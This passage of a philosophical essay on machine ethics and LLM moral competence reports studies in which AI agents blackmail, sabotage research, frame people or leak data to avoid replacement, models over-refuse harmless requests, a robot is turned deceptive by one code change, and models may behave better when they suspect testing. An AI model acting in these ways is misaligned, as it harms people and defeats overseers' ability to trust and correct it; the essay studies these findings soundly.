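Under this principle, a health worker should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit. The worker should therefore accept the refusal in all nine cases where it is fully autonomous and in two of the other nine, and challenge it in the remaining seven. The ethicists agreed with the principle's answers in the 14 cases that the program had not been given, and the Andersons believe that nobody had stated the principle before.

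The patient with the mild complications is one of the 18 cases. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson score accepting that patient's refusal as −1, −1, +2 and trying again as +1, +1, −1. The differences in favour of accepting are −2, −2 and +3. The +3 for autonomy is enough, so the health worker should accept the refusal, which is the opposite of the utilitarian result. If the patient were refusing because of a false rumour, accepting would score only +1 on autonomy. The differences in favour of trying again would then be +2, +2 and −2, which meets the condition for harm, so the health worker should try again.

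A simpler program would give each duty a fixed weight and add up the scores. Anderson and colleagues considered this too crude, and two of their training cases show why. In the chemotherapy case, 2 points of harm and 2 of benefit outweigh 2 points of autonomy, so a point of harm and a point of benefit must together be worth more than a point of autonomy. But in the case of the fatal infection, 3 points of autonomy outweigh 4 of harm and 4 of benefit, so the same pair must be worth less than three quarters of a point of autonomy. No positive weights satisfy both. The learned principle avoids the problem by giving a fully autonomous refusal a kind of veto, which is roughly how medical ethicists think about it. So the program found a real pattern in their judgements that a simple sum would have missed.

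However, much of the ethical judgement comes before the principle applies. Somebody has to decide whether a refusal is fully autonomous, and that decision alone settles half of the 18 cases. In MedEthEx, the advice program that Anderson and colleagues built around the principle, the user answers questions about the patient and the program converts the answers into scores. Nao lacks even this information, because the doctor enters nothing about the patient's reasons for refusing. The principle that Anderson and Anderson report for Nao also omits the condition that the refusal isn't fully autonomous. Taken literally, it would have Nao press the religious patient whose refusal MedEthEx would accept.

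### Where explicit agency begins

The Andersons consider a machine that applies this principle an explicit ethical agent, if only minimally. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues deny that picking the best option from a table of numbers is ethical reasoning, and they tried to define the boundary formally.

One of their examples is a robotic floor cleaner that might push a toddler down some stairs. Suppose it can go around the child, stop, or carry on and push them. The definitions use three sets of actions. The first contains the actions that are really permitted, judged by what people expect of the machine. The second contains the actions the machine treats as permitted. The third contains the actions that would prove the machine defective, because the manufacturer has promised they will never happen. The first and third sets do not overlap.

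The cleaner is an implicit ethical agent in this situation if:

- everything it treats as permitted really is permitted
- all the actions it treats as permitted are ethically equivalent, so that it never has to tell better from worse
- every other action would be a defect

It is an explicit ethical agent if:

- whenever it treats an action as permitted, it also treats every ethically equivalent action as permitted
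- whenever it treats two actions as equivalent, either both are really permitted or neither is
- at least one forbidden action would not be a defect

No machine can be both an implicit and an explicit agent in the same situation. An implicit agent does something forbidden only if it is defective, whereas an explicit agent must be able to do so without being defective. A cleaner whose manufacturer can guarantee that it will never push a child is therefore implicit. A cleaner without this guarantee can be explicit, provided it distinguishes pushing the child from stopping and going around.

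Oddly, this means that if a mathematician proved that the explicit cleaner would never push anybody, the cleaner would become an implicit agent, even though nobody had changed it. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues are interested in legal liability, so it makes sense for them to ask what a manufacturer can promise, but that is a poor guide to what the machine knows.

Moor concedes that the difference may sometimes be a matter of degree. This conflicts less with such a sharp definition than it seems to, because the definition applies to one situation at a time. A machine could be an explicit agent in many situations or in only a few, and so be more or less explicit overall.

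Dyrkolbotn and colleagues also doubt that a machine's justifications are good evidence of its ethical competence. Different ethical theories can recommend the same act for different reasons, so a machine could give respectable reasons that had nothing to do with why it acted. This is less of a problem for Nao, which would cite the principle it uses in its calculation, than for machines that might produce their explanations separately from their decisions, possibly including language models.

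### The labels and the Chinese room

Even a truthful citation might not express knowledge. If somebody replaced the words "harm", "benefit" and "autonomy" in the program with X, Y and Z, it would give the same answers. The same four conditions could also rank hotels by price, quietness and distance from the station. The word "duty" helps the designers and users, but its only role inside the machine is the one the designers programmed.

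The best-known version of this objection is about language. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued that running a program is never enough by itself to give a machine thoughts that are about something. In the paper's central thought experiment, Searle, who knows no Chinese, is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching some of the symbols with others. By following the rules, he can send out answers that convince the people outside that he speaks Chinese, but he still doesn't understand a word. Searle argues that a computer running the same program would be in the same position, because "no computer, qua computer, has anything the man does not have" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, one of the argument's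 two key claims is that syntax, the rules for handling symbols, isn't enough for semantics, which is what the symbols mean.

An ethics room would be much easier to operate. A person could receive three numbers, check them against the four conditions and send back a one or a two. They would be giving sound advice about dying patients without knowing that the numbers had anything to do with patients.

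Searle's main opponents are functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by what causes it, what it causes and how it connects with other states, whatever material it consists of. They usually reply that the man is only part of the room, and that the whole system understands Chinese, just as a person can understand Chinese although no single brain cell does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Functionalists reply that a system running inside someone's head might understand things that the person doesn't. Philosophers still disagree about this.

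Moor's defence of explicit agents has something in common with functionalism. He asks why doing ethics should require consciousness when a chess program plays chess without it. He thinks the machine only needs to receive the necessary information and process it acceptably. The comparison with chess helps only up to a point, because a bishop in chess is whatever moves as a bishop does, so a program that handles the moves correctly has left nothing out. Harm happens to patients, and a program can handle the number labelled "harm" correctly while the patient suffers in a way that the number doesn't reflect.

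Moor also suggests predicting what a robot will do by treating it as if it believed certain ethical principles and wanted to do right. He accepts that people can use this approach purely as a tool, and he applies it to a word processor, which he describes as "believing" that a word is misspelt. By that standard Nao knows some ethics, but only in the sense that a spellchecker knows English.

Functionalism itself is more demanding, and it probably gives little support to the claim that Nao knows what harm is. A nurse who knows what harm is can recognise it in forms nobody has mentioned, worry about it, ask about it and change plans because of it. Nao's harm score depends on the doctor's estimates and the time since the missed dose, and its only effect is to make a reminder or an e-mail more likely. If the patient said the tablets caused dizziness, the score would stay the same. So Searle and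 the functionalists could agree that Nao doesn't know what harm is. They would disagree about a machine in which the idea of harm had all the connections it has in the nurse. A functionalist would say this machine knew what harm was, while Searle would say it was still only following rules for symbols.

### Good principles and bad behaviour

Even a machine with perfect ethical judgement could behave badly. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs shows this with an imaginary robot in a room full of soda-can towers. The robot's only ethical rule is that it must not knock down a tower that doesn't belong to its operator. The operator wants the red tower knocked down, but it belongs to someone who isn't there.

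The robot refuses a direct order to knock down the red tower of cans. The operator then steers it until it faces the tower and tells it to go straight, and it drives into the cans. The robot has no way to infer that going straight will knock the tower down. The programmer can add that inference, but will then have to deal with towers hidden behind other towers and towers that topple into their neighbours. A robot that could work out every such consequence might spend so long on irrelevant ones that it never got anything done. This is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of getting a machine to consider what is relevant to an action without having to consider everything else.

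The operator can also lie. Briggs describes a robot that believes whatever it hears, including that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is green. An improved robot trusts its sensors but still believes an operator who says that the owner has given the tower away. Another robot stops believing anyone who has given it a forbidden order. This defeats the liar but also makes the robot useless to an honest person who has forgotten which tower is which. Briggs concludes that the robot has to work out whether the operator knows the rule, realises that the order would break it, and wants the robot to go ahead anyway.

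These failures don't all count against the robot's knowledge of ethics. Honest people also fall for lies about who owns what, which is a mistake about the facts rather than about right and wrong. Driving into the tower is a more serious failure, because the robot can see the tower and has the correct rule but doesn't recognise that it is about to do what the rule forbids. A person who recognised vandalism only when somebody called it vandalism would know very little about respecting property.

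In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) ran experiments with real Nao robots, the same model the Andersons used. They based the task on the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. A red robot played the human player, and a blue robot was its assistant. The player had to walk to one of two marked spots on the floor, which served as buttons. Only the assistant knew which one was correct.

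About once a second, the assistant considered five options: doing nothing, walking to the left or right button, and pointing to the left or right button. For each option it predicted where both robots would end up, on the assumption that the player would go wherever it pointed. Then it calculated how good the outcome would be for each robot:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance in metres between the robot's final position and the wrong button. A robot that ends up on the wrong button gets a q of about 0.08, and one that ends up a metre away gets more than 0.99.

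Vanderelst and Winfield ran the experiment with three versions of the assistant, changing only the line of code that decides whose q matters:

- The ethical robot maximised the player's q. It did nothing when the player was heading for the correct button. When the player was heading for the wrong one, it waved its arms towards the correct one, and the player changed course.
- The competitive robot maximised its own q. It walked to the correct button whatever the player did. If the player was going there too, it got in the way.
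- The aggressive robot maximised the player's q with a minus sign in front of it. When the player was heading for the correct button, it pointed to the wrong one, and the player went there. When the player was already making a mistake, it did nothing. It never went to the correct button itself, because it had no interest in winning.

The "human" in these experiments was a robot that trusted the assistant by design, so the results don't show how easily a real person would be fooled. Vanderelst and Winfield say the results are hardly surprising, but they worry that a dishonest manufacturer, a careless user or a hacker could make similar changes to robots in the real world. They think this risk raises serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into driverless cars and other machines that people's safety depends on. They admit that criminals can also hack cars that have no ethical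 rules, but they think those cars would be much harder to turn into weapons.

The experiments also make it hard to say where a robot's ethical knowledge is. All three assistants could predict what the player would do and had the same information about which outcome was good for the player. If that information was ethical knowledge, the aggressive robot had as much of it as the ethical robot, and used it as a swindler uses knowledge of what a victim wants. If the ethical knowledge was in the line of code that changed, a minus sign was enough to destroy it. The Andersons' medical principle is just as easy to reverse. If a programmer swapped the two options in the final comparison, the program would recommend the worse one in all 18 cases while still scoring every duty correctly.

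## Knowing that an act is right and understanding why

The Andersons' medical program agrees with ethicists in all 18 of its cases. A medical student who had memorised the 18 answers would agree with them too, but would not know what to do in a new kind of case, because the student would know which decisions are right without understanding why. Philosophers disagree about what understanding adds to knowledge. This affects how to interpret language models, which produce moral explanations as fluently as answers.

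### What understanding adds

The philosopher Alison Hills describes moral understanding as a set of abilities. Suppose it is wrong to hide medicine in a competent patient's food, because this takes away a choice that belongs to the patient. Someone who understands why it is wrong can normally:

- follow another person's explanation of why it is wrong
- explain it in their own words
- conclude that it is wrong from the fact that it takes away the patient's choice
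- draw the right conclusion from a similar reason in a similar case, such as that of a financial adviser who moves a client's savings without asking
- give the right reason when told that hiding the medicine is wrong
- give the right reason when told that a similar act, such as the adviser's, is wrong

Knowing why takes much less than understanding why. A student who hears all this from a trustworthy teacher knows both the verdict and the reason for it. But if the student can't see that the adviser is doing something similar, Hills would say that the student doesn't understand the reason.

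Most people are happy to take an expert's word for the boiling point of mercury, but it seems odder to take someone's word that eating meat is wrong without seeing why. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* cites Guy Fletcher, who thinks pure deference on moral questions seems problematic in a way that other deference doesn't, and Robert Hopkins, who thinks testimony can provide moral knowledge but that some further norm may make relying on it wrong. In *Moral Testimony* (2013), Hills surveys possible explanations for this contrast, including that people ought to use their own moral understanding and that deferring damages their character. Altepeter, in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, quotes Hills's comparison between a virtuous person, who is "her own moral compass", and someone who only has access to one.

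The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) replies that this makes deference less than ideal, but not bad. It accepts that testimony gives people knowledge at best, but denies that they would understand more if they ignored reliable advice. This seems right about a new nurse who follows a good colleague's advice before understanding the reasons for it. Similarly, a machine with poor judgement would do better to follow a reliable adviser.

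Paulina Sliwa, who holds that moral credit requires moral knowledge, thinks Hills separates understanding from knowledge too sharply. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, she argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. On this view, the student with the memorised answers lacks a way of getting more moral knowledge, rather than something beyond knowledge. Sliwa also finds Hills's list too narrow because it can't account for the importance of first-hand experience. A former patient whose doctors talked over their head may understand what is wrong with that better than an ethicist who can explain it more clearly.

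Hills's list doesn't mention experience, so a machine could qualify as understanding why an act is right by explaining and applying reasons well, unless it only manipulates symbols without understanding them, as Searle argued of the Chinese room. Sliwa's account makes it harder for a machine without experiences to qualify, because such a machine might miss wrongs that people learn to recognise by suffering them. But both accounts imply that someone who understands will usually get new cases right, and researchers can test that.

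### Right answers and relevant considerations

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), by Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities, centers its proposals on a distinction between moral performance and moral competence. Co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, explained the distinction to the UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service. A model shows moral performance if it produces morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence if it does so on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

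Performance is weak evidence of competence because language models have been trained on most of what people have written about morality, including the standard test questions and commentary on them. Haas and colleagues therefore want new questions that would mislead a model that was guessing, such as a case of artificial insemination with complicated family relationships. They also want testers to vary the details of each question, because a competent model's answer should change only when the details matter morally. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not usually when it is part of planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. May doesn't believe that current systems have this competence, though he thinks future ones might.

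Delphi, an earlier system that learned from crowdsourced moral judgements, failed this kind of test badly. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* repeats some examples from Delphi's developers. Delphi classified torturing a cat in secret as cruel, but as okay "if others don't see it". It classified genocide as wrong, but as okay "if it creates jobs". Delphi had learned which phrases tend to go with approval, and adding a pleasant phrase could reverse its judgement even of an atrocity.

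The best language models are much better at picking out what matters. In a 2025 experiment reported in *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues had people and models analyse twelve short cases by listing the morally relevant features, linking these to reasons, and arguing for a conclusion. Judges who didn't know who had written each answer rated the models' answers at least as highly as the people's. But the models did worse when the researchers added irrelevant detail to the cases.

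In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar, one of the researchers, describes several later experiments from the same laboratory. One re-examined MoReBench, a test in which philosophers wrote detailed criteria for judging the analysis of 1,000 cases. There are more than 23,000 criteria, according to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*. The best models scored only 60% to 70%, but nobody knew how well a person would do. When Lazar and a colleague gave models the philosophers' task of writing the criteria, the models' scores rose as high as 89%. Some of the remaining gap came from ambiguities in the philosophers' criteria.

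These models can clearly explain moral reasons in their own words, even in unfamiliar cases. Those abilities make up a good part of Hills's list, but fluent imitation would produce the same explanations. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues warned that the reasons a machine gives may not be the ones behind its decision. Lazar accepts that current models can easily produce a justification for either side of a problem.

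Most tests don't measure whether a machine understands why an act is right. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, reviewed 69 papers and found that most present a ready-made case and score the verdict. A ready-made case also makes the task easier, because whoever reduced a real situation to a few hundred words has already decided which details to keep.

### Changing the wording

If a model's verdict depends on the moral reasons in a case, it should stay the same when the wording changes but those reasons don't. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' verdicts often changed with the wording. Renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' answers, and they concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences could not be upheld.

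*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which used 2,939 real conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. A separate model rewrote each post in eleven ways without changing the underlying conflict. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or gave no verdict.

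Removing a sentence or changing a trivial detail changed 7.5% of verdicts. This is hardly more than noise, since the models gave a different verdict in 4% to 13% of cases when asked the same question again. Retelling the story from a different point of view, without the forum's slang, changed 24.3%. The format of the prompt had the largest effect. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied it, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict or moving the instructions to a different part of the prompt, the verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time.

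These results count against the view that the four models understood the cases, but some of the changes are less damaging than they look. A switch from blaming the narrator to blaming everyone counts as a changed verdict, even though the narrator is still at fault. The point of view can also carry information, because people who describe their own quarrels may leave things out. For the comparison of formats, the researchers chose equal numbers of cases from four kinds of verdict, including "no one at fault", which was the least stable, so agreement would probably be higher in an ordinary mix of cases.

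Some of the rewrites added a short remark by the narrator. Models put more blame on narrators who said they had reacted this way before, which is defensible because a pattern of bad behaviour can be relevant to blame. They also put more blame on narrators who said that most people they had talked to thought it was an overreaction. Here the models were relying on moral testimony. Other people's disapproval may be evidence that an act was wrong, but it doesn't make the act wrong, and a judge with Hills's kind of understanding would mostly look at the act.

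Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put an emotional but irrelevant description before each case, such as one of a foul smell or a pleasant picnic. In one set of cases, one option was obviously better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run driver. Unpleasant distractors made Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, an average of 30 percentage points less likely to choose the better option. But much of this drop came from adding any text at all, because no model was more than 9 points worse with an unpleasant distractor than with a neutral one. Emotional tone had a larger effect when models judged other people's conduct. Gemma-3-4B, another small model, was 53 points more likely to call an everyday action wrong after unpleasant text than after neutral text.

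Irrelevant details can influence people too. Shaw and colleagues took the idea from experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. If such effects ruled out understanding, few people would understand why an act is right.

Lazar's laboratory later used the same kind of distractor and reached a more favourable result. It asked models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, with and without distracting material, and the two lists largely matched for all but a very weak model. The earlier and later results are compatible, because a model can list the same features in both conditions and still weigh them differently when it reaches a verdict.

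### Changing the facts

A competent model's answers must be stable, but they must also change when the morally relevant facts do. A test of stability alone would pass a model that gave the same answer in every case.

Lazar and two colleagues tested this by asking models for help getting around a rule. In some cases, helping would harm nobody, and either the rule was unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no authority, or there was a good reason for an exception. In the control cases, a refusal was clearly justified. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both kinds of case. xAI's Grok made the opposite mistake and helped with many obviously harmful requests. Claude and Gemini distinguished the cases better, though they also refused some harmless requests.

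The justification for refusing made almost no difference to whether GPT refused, but its refusals in the control cases would have looked like good judgement if no other cases had been measured. This is what Haas and colleagues mean by performance without competence. Lazar blames training rather than a lack of ability, so the models may well have been able to see that a rule was absurd while still refusing to help anyone break it.

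Another of Lazar's experiments tested whether a model's judgements fit together. The researchers wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each better than the one before, which might run from saving one life to saving many. Models put the statements in the expected order about 97% of the time. The researchers then compared every statement with 30 unrelated ones, 20 times each. If saving ten people is better than saving five, it should win at least as often against any fixed alternative, such as a donation to a museum.

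The best models scored between 70% and 80% for keeping to the order in these comparisons. A base model, trained only to predict text, scored 10%. Some of the failures may be due to chance, since 20 comparisons give only a rough estimate of how often a statement wins. Still, models that could rank the statements directly did not always follow that ranking when they had to use it. A student who can recite that more lives matter more, but doesn't reliably apply it, lacks the abilities that Hills cares about most.

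Models were more coherent on subjects close to those their developers had trained them on. Lazar suspects that training gives a model a consistent character only on familiar subjects, and that on others it reverts to the jumble of viewpoints in its original data.

### Inside the model

Experiments on behaviour can't show whether a reason caused a verdict or only accompanied it. With a language model, researchers can sometimes look for the cause directly, because they can read and alter the model's internal activity while it runs.

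Lazar cites *Persona Vectors* (2025), in which Runjin Chen and colleagues had models answer questions while following opposite instructions, for example to be malicious or to be helpful, and computed the average difference in the models' internal activity. When they added this difference back while a model answered an ordinary question, its answers became more malicious. So the difference affects what the model does, as well as reflecting a trait in the text.

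This shows that something like a moral disposition has an identifiable cause inside a model, but not that the model understands why malice is bad. Turning the trait up is closer to what Vanderelst and Winfield did when they changed one line of code and turned their helpful robot treacherous. Evidence of understanding would have to be more specific. For example, researchers would need to find an internal representation of consent that is active however the case is worded, and then show that suppressing it changes the model's verdict on hidden medicine but not on a broken promise.

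### Rules and reasons in the developers' documents

Companies that train language models have had to decide how much to rely on rules and how much to explain the reasons for them. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude and is used in training. The previous version was a list of separate principles, while the new one mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways and sets fixed rules only for some cases where the stakes are especially high.

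Anthropic argues for explanations on the grounds that narrow rules can teach the wrong lesson. Suppose it trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't help the person. Claude might learn that it is the kind of system that cares more about protecting itself from blame than about helping, and this could affect its behaviour elsewhere.

The constitution also asks Claude to put safety ahead of its other ethical aims, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight at this stage of AI development. It explains that training may have left Claude with mistaken beliefs or bad values without Claude being aware of it. This request for deference comes with an explanation, and a person with good reason to distrust their own judgement could accept it without giving up on understanding.

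*Governing AI through character*, a critical study of Anthropic's public texts, points out that Anthropic keeps much of the moral judgement for itself. It chooses the principles and the thresholds, and it classifies some of Claude's disagreement as legitimate and some as misalignment. But people also get their first moral ideas from parents and teachers they didn't choose, and many come to understand those ideas later, so Anthropic's role doesn't necessarily mean that Claude has no moral compass of its own.

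OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, used to rely more on rules. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) calls it a formal framework for model behaviour. In October, OpenAI announced a substantial revision in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The guidance now rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent (the foundation), harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI kept some firm boundaries but dropped much of the detailed advice on style, because it thinks more capable models will need judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover. It is also looking for ways to teach models why the principles matter. The two companies' approaches are now closer than they were when Lazar tested GPT's refusals.

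### Training on reasons

Researchers at Anthropic have tested whether explanations make conduct more reliable. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used three fictional scenarios in which a model working as an agent could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, took this kind of action in 22% of runs on average.

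The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI system faced similar situations and didn't take the unethical option. They then tried examples in which the AI system behaved the same way but also discussed its ethics and values. Finally, they tried a quite different set of conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI system only gave advice. The table shows how often the model misbehaved after each kind of training. A token is a word or part of a word.

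| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None of the below | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite | about 3 million | 19% |

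The advice result is the most interesting because the model was trained to advise people but tested on its own actions. The training conversations contained no tools to misuse and no threat to the AI system, so copying their surface features would have helped little. But someone who could explain to a friend why blackmail is wrong, and understood the explanation, would also see why they shouldn't do it themselves. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in less familiar situations more often than later models did.

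The last row of the table, however, shows that training on the advice barely helped without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. The answers were already ethical advice before that step, presumably with reasons, so it isn't enough for the training data to contain reasons. Either the reasons have to be good ones, or the rewriting changed something else that mattered, such as how firmly the answers rejected wrongdoing. The earlier comparison has a similar weakness. To get examples with more ethical reasoning, the researchers told the model that wrote them to be transparent, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, which may have changed more than the explanations.

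In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) separated the reasons from the examples more cleanly. They trained two copies of a small model on documents that gave different reasons for the same preferences in cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. The first copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second copy's to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

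Reasons therefore strongly influence how a model extends what it has learned. Both copies could apply a reason to new cases, as Hills requires. But the experiment worked equally well with either reason, and each copy had learned its reason without any way to determine which was the better justification for liking cream cheese.

Li and colleagues then used the method on more serious conduct. They wrote a specification explaining, for example, why fear of being shut down can distort judgement. They trained models on documents about the specification, then on simple conversations that showed the desired behaviour. They tested the models as e-mail agents that could harm people or leak data to avoid being replaced. The rate of misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training only on conversations that included written reasoning left the rates at 48% and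 14%. The test's format was new to the models, but the documents had already discussed self-preservation at length.

The advantage also depended on how many examples the models were trained on. When Li and colleagues increased the number of conversations to 80,000, training on conversations with written reasoning alone brought Qwen3-32B close to zero misbehaviour. The test was then too easy to show whether the documents still helped.

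Li and colleagues compared explaining rules with making them more detailed, by starting with five rules and adding either the reasons behind them or an equal length of subrules. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, but the reasons were better at preventing models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with subrules. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 0% with reasons and to 2% with subrules. Similarly, people who know what a rule is for are harder to fool with a clever reading of it.

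### A character or an understanding

These improvements have at least one explanation that doesn't involve understanding. According to Anthropic's theory, the *persona selection model*, present training methods produce human-like behaviour in AI assistants by default. On this view, a model learns from its original data to produce many characters, and later training selects one. Good advice would make it more likely that this character is a decent one, who wouldn't blackmail people.

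Some of Kutasov and colleagues' other results fit this explanation well. Training on documents about the constitution together with stories about admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Many of the stories described the character's reasons as well as its actions, but the researchers admit that any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might have worked. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI system in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although a name is irrelevant to the ethics of sabotage.

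Training on ethical dilemmas may also make a model more likely to suspect that a dramatic scenario is a test. Low rates of misbehaviour would then partly reflect the model's caution when it thinks it is being observed, and would be weaker evidence of how it behaves when it believes the situation is real.

The character explanation doesn't rule out understanding altogether. A character who reliably notices what matters, explains it and acts on it in new situations has most of what Hills lists. If a model kept to that character everywhere, it isn't obvious what would be missing. So far, models don't quite keep to it everywhere. After training on the constitution, Kutasov and colleagues' models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. The gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a later and much better behaved model. At least part of what these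 models had learned was therefore knowledge about Claude that they didn't apply to themselves.

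## Must an agent be able to be tempted?

Suppose a later model applied everything it knew about ethics to itself. It could explain why blackmail is wrong and recognise it however it was disguised, and it would never blackmail anyone. In Drew McDermott's terms, it would be an excellent ethical reasoner that also had the power to act, but it might still not be an ethical-decision maker.

### McDermott's argument

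McDermott thinks that ethical reasoning differs from other reasoning mainly in being extremely difficult. An ethical reasoner has to draw analogies between cases, decide whether a vague precept applies, and settle conflicts between precepts. Even if programmers solved all these problems and then gave the program control of a robot, McDermott argues, they would not have built an ethical-decision maker. The argument runs roughly as follows:

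1. An ethical-decision maker has to know what an ethical conflict is.
2. An ethical conflict is a clash between an agent's self-interest and what ethics prescribes.
3. An agent that could never be in such a clash does not know what one is.
4. When a program seems to be in such a clash, it is not really in one.
5. So giving a good ethical reasoner the power to act does not make it an ethical-decision maker.

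The third step is a reconstruction, but the argument needs something like it. Without that step, a program that had never been in a conflict might still know what conflicts are, just as a historian can know what a siege is without having been in one.

Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong dose, but the patient comes to no harm and nobody else notices. The nurse knows that the mistake belongs in the patient's record, but recording it will mean a disciplinary hearing. In their *Introduction* (2011) to the part of a book that includes McDermott's *What Matters to a Machine?*, Anderson and Anderson say that his standard case is this kind of moral temptation, in which a person knows what is right, but their own interest, or that of someone they care about, inclines them to do something else. McDermott blames such predicaments on "the idiosyncratic architecture of the human brain", which he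 thinks is almost impossible to automate.

Huckleberry Finn knows what it is like to be torn, but he is wrong about which choice is ethical. Knowing what temptation is therefore differs from knowing what is right, so McDermott's requirement goes beyond ethical knowledge and needs its own argument.

### Uncertainty and reluctance

In *Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics* (2011), Susan Leigh Anderson objected to McDermott's definition of "ethical dilemma". As Anderson and Anderson summarise the dispute, few ethicists would use the term as McDermott does. Ethicists normally mean a situation in which several acts are possible and it is unclear which is right. The nurse who made the mistake has no doubt about what is right.

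In their part of *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), the Andersons describe a patient who asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine. Respect for the patient's autonomy favours fetching it, while the duty to prevent harm may favour refusing. If the doctor has asked the robot to report heavy drinking, which could be a sign of depression or react dangerously with the patient's medicine, the robot should contact the doctor and not bring the wine. The robot has to answer a difficult question, but it isn't tempted to give the wrong answer.

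Dilemmas and temptations also call for different remedies. Better information about the patient's medicine would help resolve the dilemma about the wine, but the tempted nurse already has all the information she needs. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson suggests that if two duties are almost evenly balanced when time runs out, a robot can choose either. That seems reasonable for a close dilemma, but a nurse who tossed a coin to decide whether to hide her mistake would already be doing something wrong.

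Anderson is right about how ethicists use the word "dilemma", but McDermott can give up the word and keep most of his argument. He already counts conflicts between precepts among the problems of ethical reasoning, so he can agree that the robot has a dilemma about the wine and say that solving it is a task for an ethical reasoner. His claim about ethical-decision makers concerns what the nurse is going through.

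However, the objection does expose a weakness in the argument. If an ethical conflict is a dilemma, an ethical-decision maker very plausibly must know what one is, because it will often have to resolve them, but then not every ethical conflict involves self-interest. If an ethical conflict is a temptation, it involves self-interest by definition, but it is not obvious that every ethical-decision maker must know what one is. McDermott therefore needs a separate reason to think that an agent can't decide ethically without knowing about temptation.

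One possible reason is that people often mistake temptations for dilemmas. Anderson and Anderson point out that when duties conflict, people are likely to emphasise whichever duty lets them rationalise serving their own interest. For example, a tired carer who wants to avoid an argument about wine may decide that the patient's autonomy matters most. Carers who know nothing about temptation would be bad at noticing this in themselves, so agents who can be tempted have a reason to know about it. But a robot with no interests of its own would have nothing to rationalise, although it might learn bad principles from people who did.

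Another reason could come from the purpose of ethics. Kuipers, in *Perspectives on Ethics of AI*, describes ethics as a set of beliefs that a society passes on to its members to encourage positive-sum interactions, in which people gain more than they lose overall. Suppose two nurses agree to cover one night shift for each other. Each gains 5 from being covered and loses 2 from covering, so both come out 3 ahead if they keep the agreement. But if one breaks her promise after her night off, she gains 5 and the other loses 2. If ethics exists to stop people from doing this, someone who had never heard of the temptation to do it would miss much of the point of promises.

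This gives McDermott some support, but Kuipers also calls ethical behaviour "nonobvious self-interest", because individuals benefit when their society thrives. If he is right, much of what looks like a clash between ethics and self-interest is a clash between short-term and long-term interest. A very far-sighted agent might rarely experience that clash, and would be no worse at ethics for it. Kuipers's description also fits some duties poorly. A dying patient, for example, will never be able to return the kindness of the nurse who sits with them.

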